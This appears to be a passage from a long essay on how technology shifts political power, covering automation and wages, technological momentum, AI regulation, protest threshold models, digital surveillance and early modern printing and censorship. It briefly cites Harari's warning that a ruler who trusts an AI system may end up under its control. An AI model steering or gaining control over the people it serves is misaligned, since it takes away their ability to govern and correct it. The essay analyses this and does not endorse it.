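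In *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999), the German sociologist Bernward Joerges called the story counterfactual and compared its many retellings to a game of Chinese whispers. He argued that New York's parkways already excluded buses, as was usual for such roads, so low bridges were not needed to keep them out. Steve Woolgar had earlier criticised Winner for treating one account of the bridges' effects as definitive. Woolgar and Geoff Cooper then disputed Joerges's version too, and Joerges replied in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999). A defender of Winner could say that a rule against buses is easier to repeal than 200 bridges are to rebuild. That would explain why Moses might have wanted low bridges, but it is not evidence that he did, so the McCormick case supports Winner's point better.

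### Who guides technology, and who gains

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson extend the argument to a thousand years of history. They argue that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages, because the effect depends on whether a technology makes additional workers more valuable, often by creating new tasks, and on whether workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

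Suppose a factory employs 100 people to make 1,000 chairs a day, and new machinery lets 10 people make the same number. Output per worker rises from 10 chairs to 100. But if the factory cannot sell more chairs, an eleventh worker adds almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or raise wages. If the machinery also lets the factory make custom furniture that needs designers and fitters, more workers become worth hiring. They may still need a union, or employers competing to hire them, to get higher pay.

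Acemoglu and Johnson use these conditions to explain why the gains spread more widely in some periods than in others. Medieval mills mainly enriched landlords and the Church, and the early factories of the Industrial Revolution did little to raise British workers' wages. Later in the nineteenth century, railways and new industries created many kinds of work, while unions and a wider right to vote gave workers more power. The United States had a similar combination for several decades after 1945. From about 1980, firms focused more on automation as unions weakened, and the wages of less-educated workers fell behind.

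The book attributes the direction of technology largely to the "vision" of people who can persuade others to follow them. Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had overseen the building of the Suez Canal, insisted that the Panama canal also be built without locks, and investors trusted him because of Suez. The project collapsed in 1889 after around 20,000 workers had died, mostly of disease. By the same reasoning, Acemoglu and Johnson want public policy to push AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them.

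Critics of the book doubt that governments can tell in advance which inventions will create new tasks for workers. Spinning machines destroyed many jobs but also made cloth cheap, which benefited poor people and later supported new trades. Economic historians also disagree about how long British wages stagnated. Unions, new industries and voting rights often grew in the same decades, so the historical cases do not show how much each contributed. The argument that higher productivity need not raise wages is stronger than the one that a better vision would have produced a particular alternative.

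The historian Jill Lepore is more concerned with government than with wages. Her 2026 book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, develops an idea from her 2024 *New Yorker* article. Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (2026) reports her warning that government is coming to run "not by the consent of people but by machines that are making decisions", and that corporations control the machines. The companies that run digital networks take over public functions, including supplying much of what voters learn about elections. Lepore does not think the process is complete, and she calls the belief that AI is inevitable a "bogus premise".

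Lepore also says that people want neither AI nor data centres. Many people do choose to use AI, but someone can find a chatbot useful and still object to a company's influence over elections. Being able to choose whether to use a product also gives people little say over whether a government department uses it to make decisions about them.

### Hughes's technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes combined the two positions by arguing that the scope for choice narrows over time. People can shape a new technology fairly easily, but changing it becomes harder once companies have invested in it, engineers have built careers around it, and laws and customers depend on it. Hughes called this resistance to change technological momentum.

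Hughes developed the idea in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry. During the First World War, BASF built large plants to make nitrogen compounds under high pressure. Afterwards its engineers applied their experience to other products, including petrol made from coal. BASF became part of IG Farben, which spent heavily on synthetic petrol, but cheap oil and the Depression made the process unprofitable. In December 1933 the Nazi government agreed to guarantee a price and a market for the petrol. Hughes thought the company's investments and skilled staff helped explain why it sought such a deal. Its directors could have abandoned the process, but at a much higher cost than ten years earlier.

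Hughes's theory helps explain Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology becomes harder to change as people learn what it does. But the theory includes no threshold at which momentum makes change impractical, so it is easier to apply to the past than to a technology that is still developing.

AI has already gained some momentum through data centres, specialised chips and a large workforce trained to use a few methods. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that regulation often arrives after developers have fixed the important design choices. They cite a survey of AI governance by MIT researchers, which found that rules concentrate on deployment and monitoring, the late stages of a system's life.

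In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut those models down, and would have let the state sue developers over severe harm. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 expanded disclosure much more than it restricted what companies may build. The veto was also a political choice, and a different governor might have signed SB 1047.

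Export controls can have a more direct effect. In April 2025 the US government told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier controls, and it recorded a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders. In July the government said it would grant licences. A few officials had stopped a large trade and then allowed it to resume within three months. On Hughes's scale, governments still had wide choice over who could buy advanced chips, but the industry's reliance on those chips would have been much harder to reverse.

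### Why elites in different countries choose alike

The main difficulty for this view is that elites in different countries often make similar choices. Saying that American managers chose automation explains little if managers with other interests, under other governments, chose it too.

*Nationale Entwicklungspfade der Fertigungstechnik* (Hirsch-Kreinsen, 2004) compares the development of numerical control for machine tools in the United States and West Germany up to the mid-1980s, using more than 30 interviews with early experts. American developers aimed for as much automation as possible, with programming done in an office away from the machine. West German developers usually preferred simpler controls, and from the 1960s many of their machines let workers enter or change instructions on the shop floor. By the mid-1970s, machines that workers programmed by hand had become very successful.

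Hirsch-Kreinsen concludes that managers' wish for control explains much less once the United States and West Germany are compared. He puts more weight on who developed the machines and who would use them. In the United States, the military worked with large laboratories and a few big firms, and many factories relied on workers with little training. In West Germany, toolmakers of many sizes worked with engineering institutes and sold to a wide range of customers, who could employ well-trained machinists. This version of the social-shaping argument is better than "managers decided" because it explains why managers in the two countries wanted different machines.

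It does not explain why both countries automated machine tools at all. In Britain, an interested elite was not enough. Hamilton's (1997) thesis on British industrial control technology describes four projects from the mid-1950s. The expected buyers did not appear, and the firms abandoned all the early projects. Numerical control probably arrived sooner because of the US Air Force, but its later success in Japan and West Germany suggests that many manufacturers had a use for it.

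Such similarities have several possible explanations, which predict different things. If managers everywhere adopted the machines to control their workers, adoption should have been fastest where workers were hardest to control. If managers were responding to competition, as Dafoe's theory suggests, firms with strong foreign rivals should have adopted them first. Imitation is also possible, since West German engineers studied American machines, but they rejected some American features, so they were not simply copying.

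In *Technological determinism is wrong*, the media scholar Lelia Green argues that culture drives change and technology is only a "second-order factor". She traces modern computing partly to the mutual suspicion of the United States and the Soviet Union, which led both to invest heavily in technology. But the two countries had very different cultures and political systems, and suspicion of an armed rival is close to what Dafoe means by military competition. Her example therefore supports his theory at least as well as her own.

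AI policy presents the same problem. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe governments loosening their AI rules in the name of innovation and competitiveness, while companies warn that they will move to less restrictive places. In 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and the European Commission proposed changes that critics said would weaken its own protections. The two governments disagreed about much else. If lobbying by the same large companies explains the similarity, each could resist the pressure by limiting those companies' influence at home. But if both mainly feared falling behind, neither could safely keep stricter rules for long without an agreement that included its rivals.

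## Three views on whom information technology strengthens

People who agree about why a technology spreads can still disagree about whom it strengthens. For information technology, there are three main views. On the liberation view, it moves power towards citizens by making information easier to obtain. On the control view, it moves power towards governments and large firms. On the amplification view, it strengthens whoever is already strong.

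Suppose a mayor takes a bribe to award a road contract. A resident has to find out, which may mean weeks of reading accounts. She then has to get other residents to act with her, and few will risk the mayor's anger alone. The mayor needs to know who is organising against him and to convince everyone else that the charge is false. The internet made it easier to learn what rulers do, coordinate with others, watch a population and persuade it, and AI is making all four easier still. The three views differ mainly over which of these tasks technology eases most and which was the real obstacle. If the residents already knew about the bribe but were afraid to act, a better way of searching the accounts would change little.

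### The liberation view

In *Liberation Technology*, the American political scientist Larry Diamond (2010) defined the term as any information and communication technology that can expand political, social and economic freedom. He meant computers, mobile phones and the internet, which, unlike radio and television, let people reply and communicate with one another.

They also made it cheaper to publish what rulers did. In 1999 two Malaysian journalists founded an online newspaper, Malaysiakini, with about $9,000 of their own money, a tiny fraction of the cost of starting a printed one. The ruling coalition dominated print and broadcasting but left the internet relatively free. By July 2008 the site had about 2.5 million visitors a month. That March the coalition had lost its two-thirds majority in parliament for the first time since independence. Diamond thought online journalism had contributed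 to the loss, but he found it hard to separate its effect from those of a better-educated population and a stronger opposition.

Diamond's Chinese example is more mixed. In March 2003 police in Guangzhou detained Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old who could not show them a residence permit, and he died three days later. Officials recorded the cause as a heart attack, but an autopsy showed that he had been beaten. When a newspaper published the story, websites across China copied it and people posted their own experiences of detention. By the end of June the government had found twelve people guilty and announced the closure of more than 800 detention centres. Local officials then jailed the newspaper's editor, who lost his job, and the authorities later arrested his defence lawyer. Diamond concluded that political organisation and deeper social forces, as well as technology, would decide whether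 democrats or autocrats gained more.

The media scholar Clay Shirky was more interested in coordination. His *The Political Power of Social Media* (2011) begins with the impeachment trial of the Philippine president Joseph Estrada. On 17 January 2001, Estrada's supporters in Congress voted to set aside key evidence. Within two hours, thousands of people had gathered at a major crossroads in Manila, partly in response to a forwarded text message telling them to go there and wear black. The head of the armed forces abandoned Estrada two days later, and he left the presidential palace on 20 January. The messages helped gather the crowd quickly, but Estrada might have outlasted it if he had kept the generals' support.

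Martin Gurri, a former CIA media analyst, gave a bleaker version of the liberation view in *The Revolt of the Public* (2014). He argued that twentieth-century elites owed much of their authority to a near-monopoly of information, which hid their mistakes. Digital media exposed the mistakes and let angry people organise, as they did in Egypt and Spain in 2011. But Gurri thought these publics agreed only on what they rejected. If so, they could bring down a government or block its plans, but they couldn't get their own policies adopted. The ability to do that is a large part of political power.

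Page extends the hopeful argument to AI. Politicians may avoid making dubious claims if they expect voters' AI agents to check each claim within seconds. He adds that this would work only if the agents served their users, and if competition and transparency stopped AI companies from slanting the answers. Otherwise, voters would depend on a company instead of on politicians' claims.

### How ten people start a protest

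The liberation view relies heavily on the idea that a little more communication can produce a much larger protest. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), showed how this could happen. He gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must join before that person will. The threshold depends on how much the person wants the protest and how much they fear arrest, and each person's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

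Granovetter used 100 people, but ten are enough. Their thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 starts protesting alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one protester and joins. That makes two, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all ten are protesting.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first protester still goes out, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so the protest stops at one. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. A reporter might describe an angry town in one case and a lone eccentric in the other, although nine of the ten people are the same.

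Letting people see who else is willing can reverse the result. Suppose everyone in the second town posts how many companions they would need. The two people with threshold 2 find each other and see that someone is already outside. If they go out together, each has the two companions they wanted. The three protesters are enough for the person with threshold 3, and the rest follow until all ten are out, though nobody has become angrier or braver. They have gained what Shirky, quoted on the blog iRevolutions, calls "shared awareness", which means that people understand a situation and know that the others do too.

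Hiding people's willingness to protest has the opposite effect. In the original town, where thresholds run from 0 to 9, if the police removed the first protester before the second person noticed, nobody else would come out. Censorship works less well once many people know how widespread the discontent is. Prospect's *The net advantage* argued that Iranians kept coordinating after their government shut down the tools that had spread news of the 2009 protests. The government still won by filling the streets with police.

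People may also hide their own views. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argued that they weigh the rewards and punishments for what they say in public against the discomfort of lying. While the opposition looks weak, most lie, so a widely hated government can appear secure. A small event that makes the opposition look larger persuades some people to speak honestly, and their example makes it safer for others. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. As late as December 1978, aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, were looking for a country to take him when his French visa expired the following April.

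Kuran's account explains why rulers might fear social media, which could reveal hidden opposition. But the Iranian revolution, like those in Eastern Europe in 1989, happened without social media, so people had other ways to discover that they were not alone. Social media can also discourage protest, because someone who expects a crowd of hundreds may stay at home if a group chat shows that only twelve plan to come.

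The ten-person example also makes protest look more fragile than it probably is. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups whose members sometimes joined a little too early or dropped out without a clear reason. This slight randomness made the outcome more predictable, because an impulsive person could fill a gap that would otherwise have stopped the protest. Suppose each of the two people with threshold 2, in the town where the protest stopped at one, has a one-in-ten chance every hour of joining the lone protester anyway. The chance that at least one of them joins is 19% in the first hour and about 72% over six hours, so the police have a good reason to arrest the first protester quickly.

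Granovetter took people's thresholds as given and did not test the model on real protests. The writer Tom Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, complained that commentators had used such theories to support talk of a "Twitter Revolution" in the Arab world and had missed important things in doing so. A crowd-counting model easily leaves out the government's response. If cameras make everyone in the original town want one more companion before joining, the thresholds run from 1 to 10, and nobody starts.

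### The control view

The Belarusian writer Evgeny Morozov became the best-known critic of the liberation view. In *Digital Power and Its Discontents* (2010), he and Shirky debated the protests that followed Iran's presidential election of 12 June 2009. Shirky pointed out that Iran had blocked Facebook a few days before the vote, when nobody knew that protests were coming. He took this as a sign that the government feared a public able to coordinate, and he thought that fear was justified. Morozov replied that governments sometimes block a service simply because they can. Cambodia's mobile operators had suspended text messages for three days around an election in 2007, and he doubted that anyone had expected a rebellion by text. The timing in Iran suggests that officials were worried, but is weak evidence that Facebook would have changed the outcome.

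Morozov's better argument was that an open network can be more useful to a government than a blocked one. He suggested that Iran blocked the web ineffectively partly because officials learned from watching their opponents organise on Facebook and Twitter. In the ten-person town, the police can learn the two cautious people's names from the same posts that bring them together. He also thought the debate focused too much on protests. The internet might make people more nationalistic, or entertain them so well that they lost interest in politics, and neither effect would be visible in the streets.

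The two men disagreed less than their reputations suggest. Shirky accepted that hierarchical organisations can act decisively in ways that loose crowds cannot, and he wondered whether a more engaged public might make some governments more brutal. In 2011 he judged that digital tools were unlikely to do protesters any immediate harm and could benefit them over time, according to Duck of Minerva's *Information Doesn't Want to be Free, People Do* (2011).

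The historian Yuval Noah Harari bases his version of the control view on how governments process information. In a 2018 article in The Atlantic, "Why Technology Favors Tyranny", he argued that twentieth-century dictatorships worked badly because no central office could handle all the information it collected. Democracies did better by leaving many decisions to many people. AI can analyse huge amounts of data in one place, so centralisation might become an advantage. This depends on whether dictators were short of analysis or of honest reports. An official afraid to report a bad harvest will give an AI system the same false figure he would have given a ministry. In *Nexus* (2024), Harari also warned that a ruler who trusts an AI system to guide him may end up under its control.

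Page's surveillance scenario is about labour. More exact figures from the Stasi's archive, the BStU, give one employee or informant for every 57 of East Germany's 16 million people, and one full-time employee for every 176. Historians had to estimate the number of informants, and DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported a revision from 174,000 to 189,000. Both ratios slightly exaggerate how closely the Stasi watched people, since some of its employees were bodyguards or passport inspectors.

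Page imagines an AI agent for every citizen that looks for early signs of disloyalty and either warns the person or alerts an official. Suppose this software reads everyone's messages in a country of 16 million and flags 1% of the population, or 160,000 people, each month. If an officer can check ten of them a day, 20 days a month, the job would take 800 officers, or one for every 20,000 inhabitants. Each officer would cover about 350 times as many people as a Stasi employee or informant did.

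The result is less impressive if the government wants to identify its opponents. Suppose 16,000 people are organising against it and the software catches 90% of them. The software has then found 14,400 opponents among the 160,000 people it flagged, so about ten harmless people come under suspicion for every real opponent. More officers could check each case carefully. A government that did not mind mistakes could instead send an automatic warning to all 160,000, which would cost almost nothing and might frighten many of them into silence.

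Automated monitoring also weakens one of Diamond's reasons for hope. In 2010 he wrote that Chinese people communicated too much online for the state to monitor and censor it all. By his figures, China had about 50,000 internet police for more than 380 million users, or one for every 7,600. Software that can read every message removes much of that limit. But a government may fall even if it knows who its opponents are. The Stasi had many informants and watched East Germans more closely than almost any other police force has watched a population, yet protesters began occupying its offices in December 1989.

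### The amplification view

Deibert and Rohozinski (2010), in *Liberation vs. Control*, called the choice between liberation and control misleading. The amplification view avoids the choice by making the result depend on who was already strong. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which is generally optimistic about what AI can do for poor countries, takes this view in its sixth chapter, *AI's Political Impact*. The chapter holds that AI "does not determine political outcomes on its own" and that they depend on who controls the technology, who makes the rules for it and who can challenge them. AI is more likely to strengthen authoritarian tendencies where institutions are weak, but it can make officials more accountable where courts are strong and citizens' groups are active.

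The chapter describes an imaginary man, Samuel, who welcomes AI cameras in his city because they are supposed to reduce traffic and speed up ambulances. The government then uses them to track people at a peaceful protest. Officials in a country with strict privacy laws and independent judges could use the cameras the same way, but they would risk more by trying. Even democracies find new uses for such systems. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Israel traced people's contacts with phone-tracking technology developed for counterterrorism, and opponents challenged the practice in court.

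Citizens can monitor the state with similar tools. In Ukraine, the anti-corruption group Transparency International runs DOZORRO, which uses machine learning to find suspicious public contracts and sends complaints to regulators and the police. Since 2017 it has reviewed thousands of risky tenders and, according to the chapter, helped save billions of dollars. This supports the amplification view, because the group needed a government that published its contracts and authorities that would accept complaints.

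Making information easier to get does not always hurt a ruler who has done badly, even in an election. The chapter reports that when Mexican voters were given unfavourable figures on local COVID-19 cases and deaths, incumbents' vote share rose. Adding a short message against polarisation reversed the effect. In both cases voters could learn about the government's performance more easily, but what they did with the information also depended on how divided they were.

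One weakness of the view is that equal improvements can still change who wins. Suppose a government employs 900 analysts and citizens' groups employ 100, and AI lets each analyst do the work of three. The government now has the equivalent of 2,700 and the groups 300, so the ratio is still nine to one. But if checking every public contract takes the work of 250 analysts without AI, the groups can do it for the first time. If the government already had all the analysts it needed, the weaker side would gain more.

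The view is also hard to disprove. If a protest succeeds, someone can say that civil society must have been stronger than it looked, and if it fails, that institutions must have been weak. To make a testable prediction, researchers have to measure the strength of courts, parties and the press before the technology arrives. The World Bank's chapter also departs from strict amplification with its prediction that AI will create new imbalances.

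### Five questions that divide the views

Each view makes different predictions about five questions that researchers can study.

| Question | Liberation view | Control view | Amplification view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can rulers block a new medium? | Only partly, because people find ways round the controls | Yes, though they may prefer to leave it open and watch | Strong states can, weak ones cannot |
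| Does control of a medium decide its effect? | Less so when anyone can publish | Yes, owners and governments can turn it to their own ends | Yes, unless courts, rivals or voters can challenge those in control |
| Does access weaken those in power? | Yes, they lose trust and votes | No, they gain ways to distract and monitor people | Yes where people can act on what they learn, and little elsewhere |
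| Who gains more from cheap coordination and monitoring? | Protesters, who previously lacked organisation | Governments, which can identify organisers early | Whichever side was better organised before |
| Does AI persuasion favour those in power? | No, opponents get the same tools and voters can check claims | Yes, because rulers can influence the models and what people see | Yes where rulers already dominate the media, less where rivals can reply |

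Some results would fit more than one view. Both the control view and the amplification view predict that a dictator will use facial recognition to prevent protests, for example. Cases where the views predict different results are better tests. If an elected government with strong courts also gained a lasting advantage from cheap monitoring, this would favour the control view. If mobile internet reduced support for rulers even where they had censored the press and crushed the opposition, the liberation view would be the hardest to dismiss.

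## Printing: can rulers stop or steer a new medium?

Johann Gutenberg introduced movable-type printing to Europe around 1450, in the German city of Mainz. By 1500 about 60 of the continent's 100 largest cities had a press, and printers had produced nearly eight million books. The Catholic Church used the press and later tried to censor it. The Ottoman Empire had no official press for books in Turkish until the 1720s. Researchers have used these differences to study what printing changed and how far rulers could control it.

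### The press and the Reformation

Printing's best-documented political effect is on the Protestant Reformation, the break with the Catholic Church that began after Martin Luther circulated his criticisms of it in 1517. In *Printing and Protestants*, the economist Jared Rubin (2014) found that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. In a 2012 version of the paper, he estimated that the effect was larger at first, at 52 points in 1530 and 44 in 1560.

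Luther's publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Reformers' pamphlets usually had about eight pages, so they were cheap and easy to hide, and preachers could read them aloud to people who could not read. Books were expensive to transport and there was no copyright, so a text usually reached a new city when a local printer copied it. People in a city a long way from any press would have seen far fewer pamphlets.

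In a simple comparison across Europe, cities with a press were somewhat less likely to become Protestant than cities without one, though the difference could be due to chance. The Catholic Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers, ordering service books and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Presses often opened in cities with a bishop, and those cities were slower to convert. When Rubin adjusted for such differences, a press raised the chance of conversion by 9 percentage points in 1560 and 11 in 1600, with no clear effect in 1530. He suspected these estimates were still too low because he had no measure of literacy in each city before printing arrived.

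Rubin therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrument. Gutenberg's assistants and business partners set up many of the early presses and kept secret the mix of metals used to cast type, so printing spread from Mainz. Cities closer to Mainz were more likely to have a press by 1500, and Rubin argues that their closeness affected whether they accepted the Reformation only through printing.

The calculation is the same as for the hill and the radio signal. Suppose 100 cities near Mainz have 20 more presses and 10 more conversions than 100 similar cities far away. A press then appears to raise a city's chance of converting by 10 ÷ 20, or 50 percentage points.

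The method fails if being near Mainz affected religion other than through printing. Luther taught at Wittenberg, about 250 miles from Mainz, and Huldrych Zwingli, another leading reformer, preached in Zürich. Cities near Mainz might have converted because they were near one of these men, so Rubin adjusted for the distance to both. He also found that distance from Mainz did not predict whether a city had a bishop, governed itself or grew quickly. These checks make the instrument plausible, but they cannot rule out the influence of differences that nobody recorded, such as literacy. In the example, if four of the ten extra conversions had another cause, the estimated effect would fall from 50 points to 30.

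The results also depend on the statistical method. An alternative that Rubin tried produced weaker results and, for 1600, a negative effect that could be due to chance. Most of his estimates have the same direction, but the size of the effect is less certain than the headline figure suggests.

His comparison also relies on regions where some cities converted and others did not, mainly in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose federation of German and neighbouring states. It cannot explain why Italy, which had many presses, remained Catholic. Printing was much older in East Asia, where Chinese printers used movable type in the eleventh century and Korean printers used metal type before Gutenberg, but no similar religious break followed. Those societies differed from Germany in too many ways for the contrast alone to explain why it didn't.

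In the German cities, many of the people who gained power already had some. Small groups of educated priests usually began the campaign for reform, and in many cities the council then took charge of it. Some councillors wanted to confiscate Church property. When peasants across much of Germany rebelled between 1524 and 1526, Luther rejected their grievances, and the lords defeated the rebels. Print helped weaken the Church, but much of the Church's power passed to councils and princes.

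### Competition between printers

A press could print for either side, so its effect depended partly on what its owner chose to publish. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) found that competition between 1454 and 1600 influenced how much local printers produced and what they printed.

Many printers had little competition. In Dittmar and Seabold's data on more than 295,000 publications, nearly 40% of the printing cities had only one firm and just over 20% had five or more. A full set of equipment cost as much as a skilled worker earned in four to ten years, which kept newcomers out, and existing firms often agreed not to compete. A lone printer who depended on the local bishop for work had good reason to refuse a Protestant pamphlet, but in a city with five firms, another might well have printed it.

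However, a lively trading city could attract both printers and religious reformers even if neither affected the other. Dittmar and Seabold therefore used printers' deaths as a source of chance variation in competition. A master printer had rare skills and contacts, and his death often upset the agreements that had kept rivals out. New firms then entered quickly, some from other cities, so a death tended to increase competition.

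Suppose two similar cities each have two printers who have agreed to share the market. In one, a printer dies in 1515 and three newcomers move in, so four firms are competing when Luther's ideas arrive two years later. In the other, both printers live until 1525. If the first city then prints many more Protestant pamphlets, competition is a likely reason, because the date of a printer's death should have little to do with local religious opinion.

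The comparison would mislead if an epidemic killed printers and also turned people against the Church. To check for this, Dittmar and Seabold recorded the deaths of retired printers, which an epidemic could also cause but which should not have opened the market. They focused on deaths shortly before 1517 because some cities later restricted religious printing, which could also have changed the number of firms.

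Cities with more competition among printers before the Reformation later printed more religious works, with the largest increase in Protestant ones. Cities where more Protestant material circulated were also more likely to pass laws establishing the Reformation. A determinist who looks only at whether a city had a press would miss this difference, but no ruler had planned it either. Guild rules did not cover printing, and governments regulated it lightly until they saw its political effects, a situation close to the dilemma Collingridge later described.

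### The Catholic indexes of forbidden books

Once the danger was clear, Catholic authorities issued indexes, or lists of forbidden books and authors. The University of Paris published the first formal one in 1544. Pope Paul IV's index of 1559 condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion but were by authors who had left the Catholic faith.

*Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) tested whether the indexes reduced the printing of banned authors. Printers eventually lose interest in most authors, so the study compared banned authors with permitted ones in the decades before and after each index, in cities within 500 kilometres of the place that issued it. Before the Paris index, the chance that printers in a given city would print a given author from the list in any one decade was 2.3%. The index lowered that chance by 1.5 percentage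 points, or about two-thirds.

Indexes generally worked better under the government that issued them. The Venetian index of 1549 reduced the chance of printing a banned author by 3 percentage points inside the republic and 1.2 points outside it. The study found no clear effect in Spain or Portugal. In Spain this was probably because the Inquisition, a heresy court founded in 1478, had already frightened printers away from such authors.

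Printers and readers also found ways round the lists. The Paris indexes pushed some of the book trade to Lyon and other provincial cities, where the Paris theologians could not enforce them, and Dutch printers gained business. A modern government that controls its country's internet connections has a better chance of closing such routes. In the Protestant cities of the Holy Roman Empire, authors on the indexes still accounted for around 60% of printing in 1550. At Oxford, according to The New York Review of Books, librarians used the Index as a guide to the best Protestant scholarship.

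The later indexes of banned books had no visible effect on the printing of Protestant authors, but those of Rome and Parma reduced the printing of other authors, including dissenters within the Catholic Church. Censorship came too late to stop the Protestant movement, but it may have helped prevent another such movement.

Becker and colleagues also found that cities grew faster if they increased the share of banned authors in what they printed. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with a population 7.5% larger in 1600. This is only an association, since a tolerant and prosperous city could have attracted both new residents and daring printers. The study's formula for the change in share subtracts the later share from the earlier one, which would reverse the finding unless the formula is a misprint.

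Censorship might have slowed growth by damaging the printing trade. Jeremiah Dittmar found in 2011 that cities with presses in the 1400s grew 60% faster than otherwise similar cities. But in his later work with Seabold, the only printing with a robust link to growth was of business manuals, which taught merchants arithmetic, bookkeeping and methods of payment. A ban on theologians would not have removed these manuals, so if it slowed growth, it must have done so in another way, perhaps by driving printers out of business or scholars out of town.

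### Printers in Venice and scholars in Italy

Venice was one of Europe's largest printing centres, and its government mostly ignored papal demands for censorship until the 1540s. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* (Comino, Galasso and Graziano, 2024) traces the change to foreign policy. In 1547 Henry VIII of England died and the emperor Charles V defeated an alliance of Protestant princes. Venice had been friendly with both England and the princes, and it now needed new allies against the Ottomans. To reassure the pope and the emperor, it set up a court to deal with heresy. The government could have refused, but military competition of the kind Dafoe describes made refusing more dangerous.

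The effect on printers began in 1559, with the first index of banned books that Venice widely enforced. Some firms had specialised in books that the censors later banned, and their output fell by about 50% relative to that of other Venetian firms. Comino and colleagues compared both groups with German and Swiss publishers and estimated that half of this gap came from the specialised firms printing less and half from their rivals printing more. So censorship shifted a good deal of business from the specialised firms to their rivals.

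Censorship also changed what people could read. The largest fall was in non-religious books, especially literature in Italian and local dialects. The exposed firms became less likely to publish contemporary literary authors, even those not named in any index. A publisher could not be sure what the censors would ban next, and a new author had reason to avoid a publisher with a bad reputation.

The loss among authors is harder to measure, because nobody can count the books that people decided not to write. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) estimated it with a mathematical model, using records of scholars at Italian universities and academies. The median published scholar active between 1470 and 1539 had 93 publications, counting separate editions. For those active between 1680 and 1749, the median was 27.

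In Blasutto and de la Croix's model, each generation takes its ideas from the previous generation's books, and people choose between work that follows Church doctrine and work that departs from it. If censors remove some of the unorthodox books, the next generation has fewer to learn from, and orthodox work becomes more attractive. Even light censorship can therefore have a large effect over time. If censors removed 18% of unorthodox books in every generation, and each generation could only reproduce what had survived, about 37% of them would remain after five generations. They estimated that this rate was enough to reduce the share of unorthodox authors from 52% to 29% in about two centuries.

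They concluded that without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher. This is not the same as 43% more publications, because each doubling of publications adds the same amount to the logarithm. About half of the effect came from talented people moving to safer subjects. If Italian incomes had not fallen, the same average would have been 12% higher. These estimates depend on the model, because there was no uncensored Italy to compare with the real one. War, plague and the loss of trade routes may also have harmed scholarship in ways that income figures do not capture.

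### The late start of Ottoman printing

In 1726 the Ottoman government gave İbrahim Müteferrika and a partner permission to print in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic script. Their first book appeared in 1729, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg's invention. The Ottomans had known about printing for most of that time. Jewish immigrants from Spain and Portugal set up a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians opened one in the 1560s, with each group printing in its own script.

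Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, attribute the delay to the sultans' need for legitimacy, meaning their subjects' belief that the sultans had a right to rule and collect taxes. Muslim religious scholars supported that belief in sermons and legal opinions. Their authority depended on teaching in person, since a student had to read a text aloud and satisfy his teacher that he understood it. Cheap books would have let people learn without these scholars, which could have weakened both the scholars and the sultan.

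The theory treats a ruler's revenue as the country's output multiplied by the share he can collect. Suppose output is 100 and the sultan collects 20% of it, or 20. Printing would raise output to 110, but it would also weaken his religious support, so he could collect only 17%, or 18.7. He is better off without the press, although the country is poorer. Suppose instead that firearms raise output to 105 through conquest and let him collect 22%. His revenue rises to 23.1, so he adopts them at once. The Ottomans did take up firearms quickly, which counts against the idea that they simply disliked new technology.

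According to Coşgel and colleagues, European rulers relied less on the Church by 1450, and universities had already broken its control over book production. A ruler who kept printers out would also have lost them to a neighbour. In the Ottoman Empire, religious leaders lost standing during the seventeenth century as a few families took many of the top posts and corruption grew. Provincial notables became more important to the government, so by the 1720s the sultan had less to lose from printing.

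It is doubtful whether the Ottoman sultans ever banned printing. Many histories cite a 1485 edict by Bayezid II, which his son supposedly renewed in 1515 with a threat of death for printers, but nobody has found the edict. Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge this, but infer a severe restriction from the language of the 1726 permission and the lack of earlier Turkish books from presses inside the empire. The historian Kathryn Schwartz argues, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, that the surviving sources do not support the idea of a ban. She traces the idea to early modern European scholars who thought the Ottomans inadequate and wanted to explain why they did not print. She also objects to asking why the Ottomans took so long to adopt print, because the question assumes that print ought to have transformed their society as it did Europe's.

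Events after 1726 suggest that weak demand was part of the reason for the delay. Ottoman Turkish presses produced only 33 books in the rest of the eighteenth century, far fewer than one would expect if a ban had been holding back eager readers. Historians generally put literacy at 2% or 3% as late as 1800. But the permission to print excluded religious books until 1802, and many people might have wanted those most. This exclusion protected the subject on which the religious scholars' authority rested, so it is better evidence for the legitimacy theory than the supposed edict against printing, which no one has found, but it does not establish that a sultan's decision caused the earlier delay.

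### What delay and redirection cost rulers

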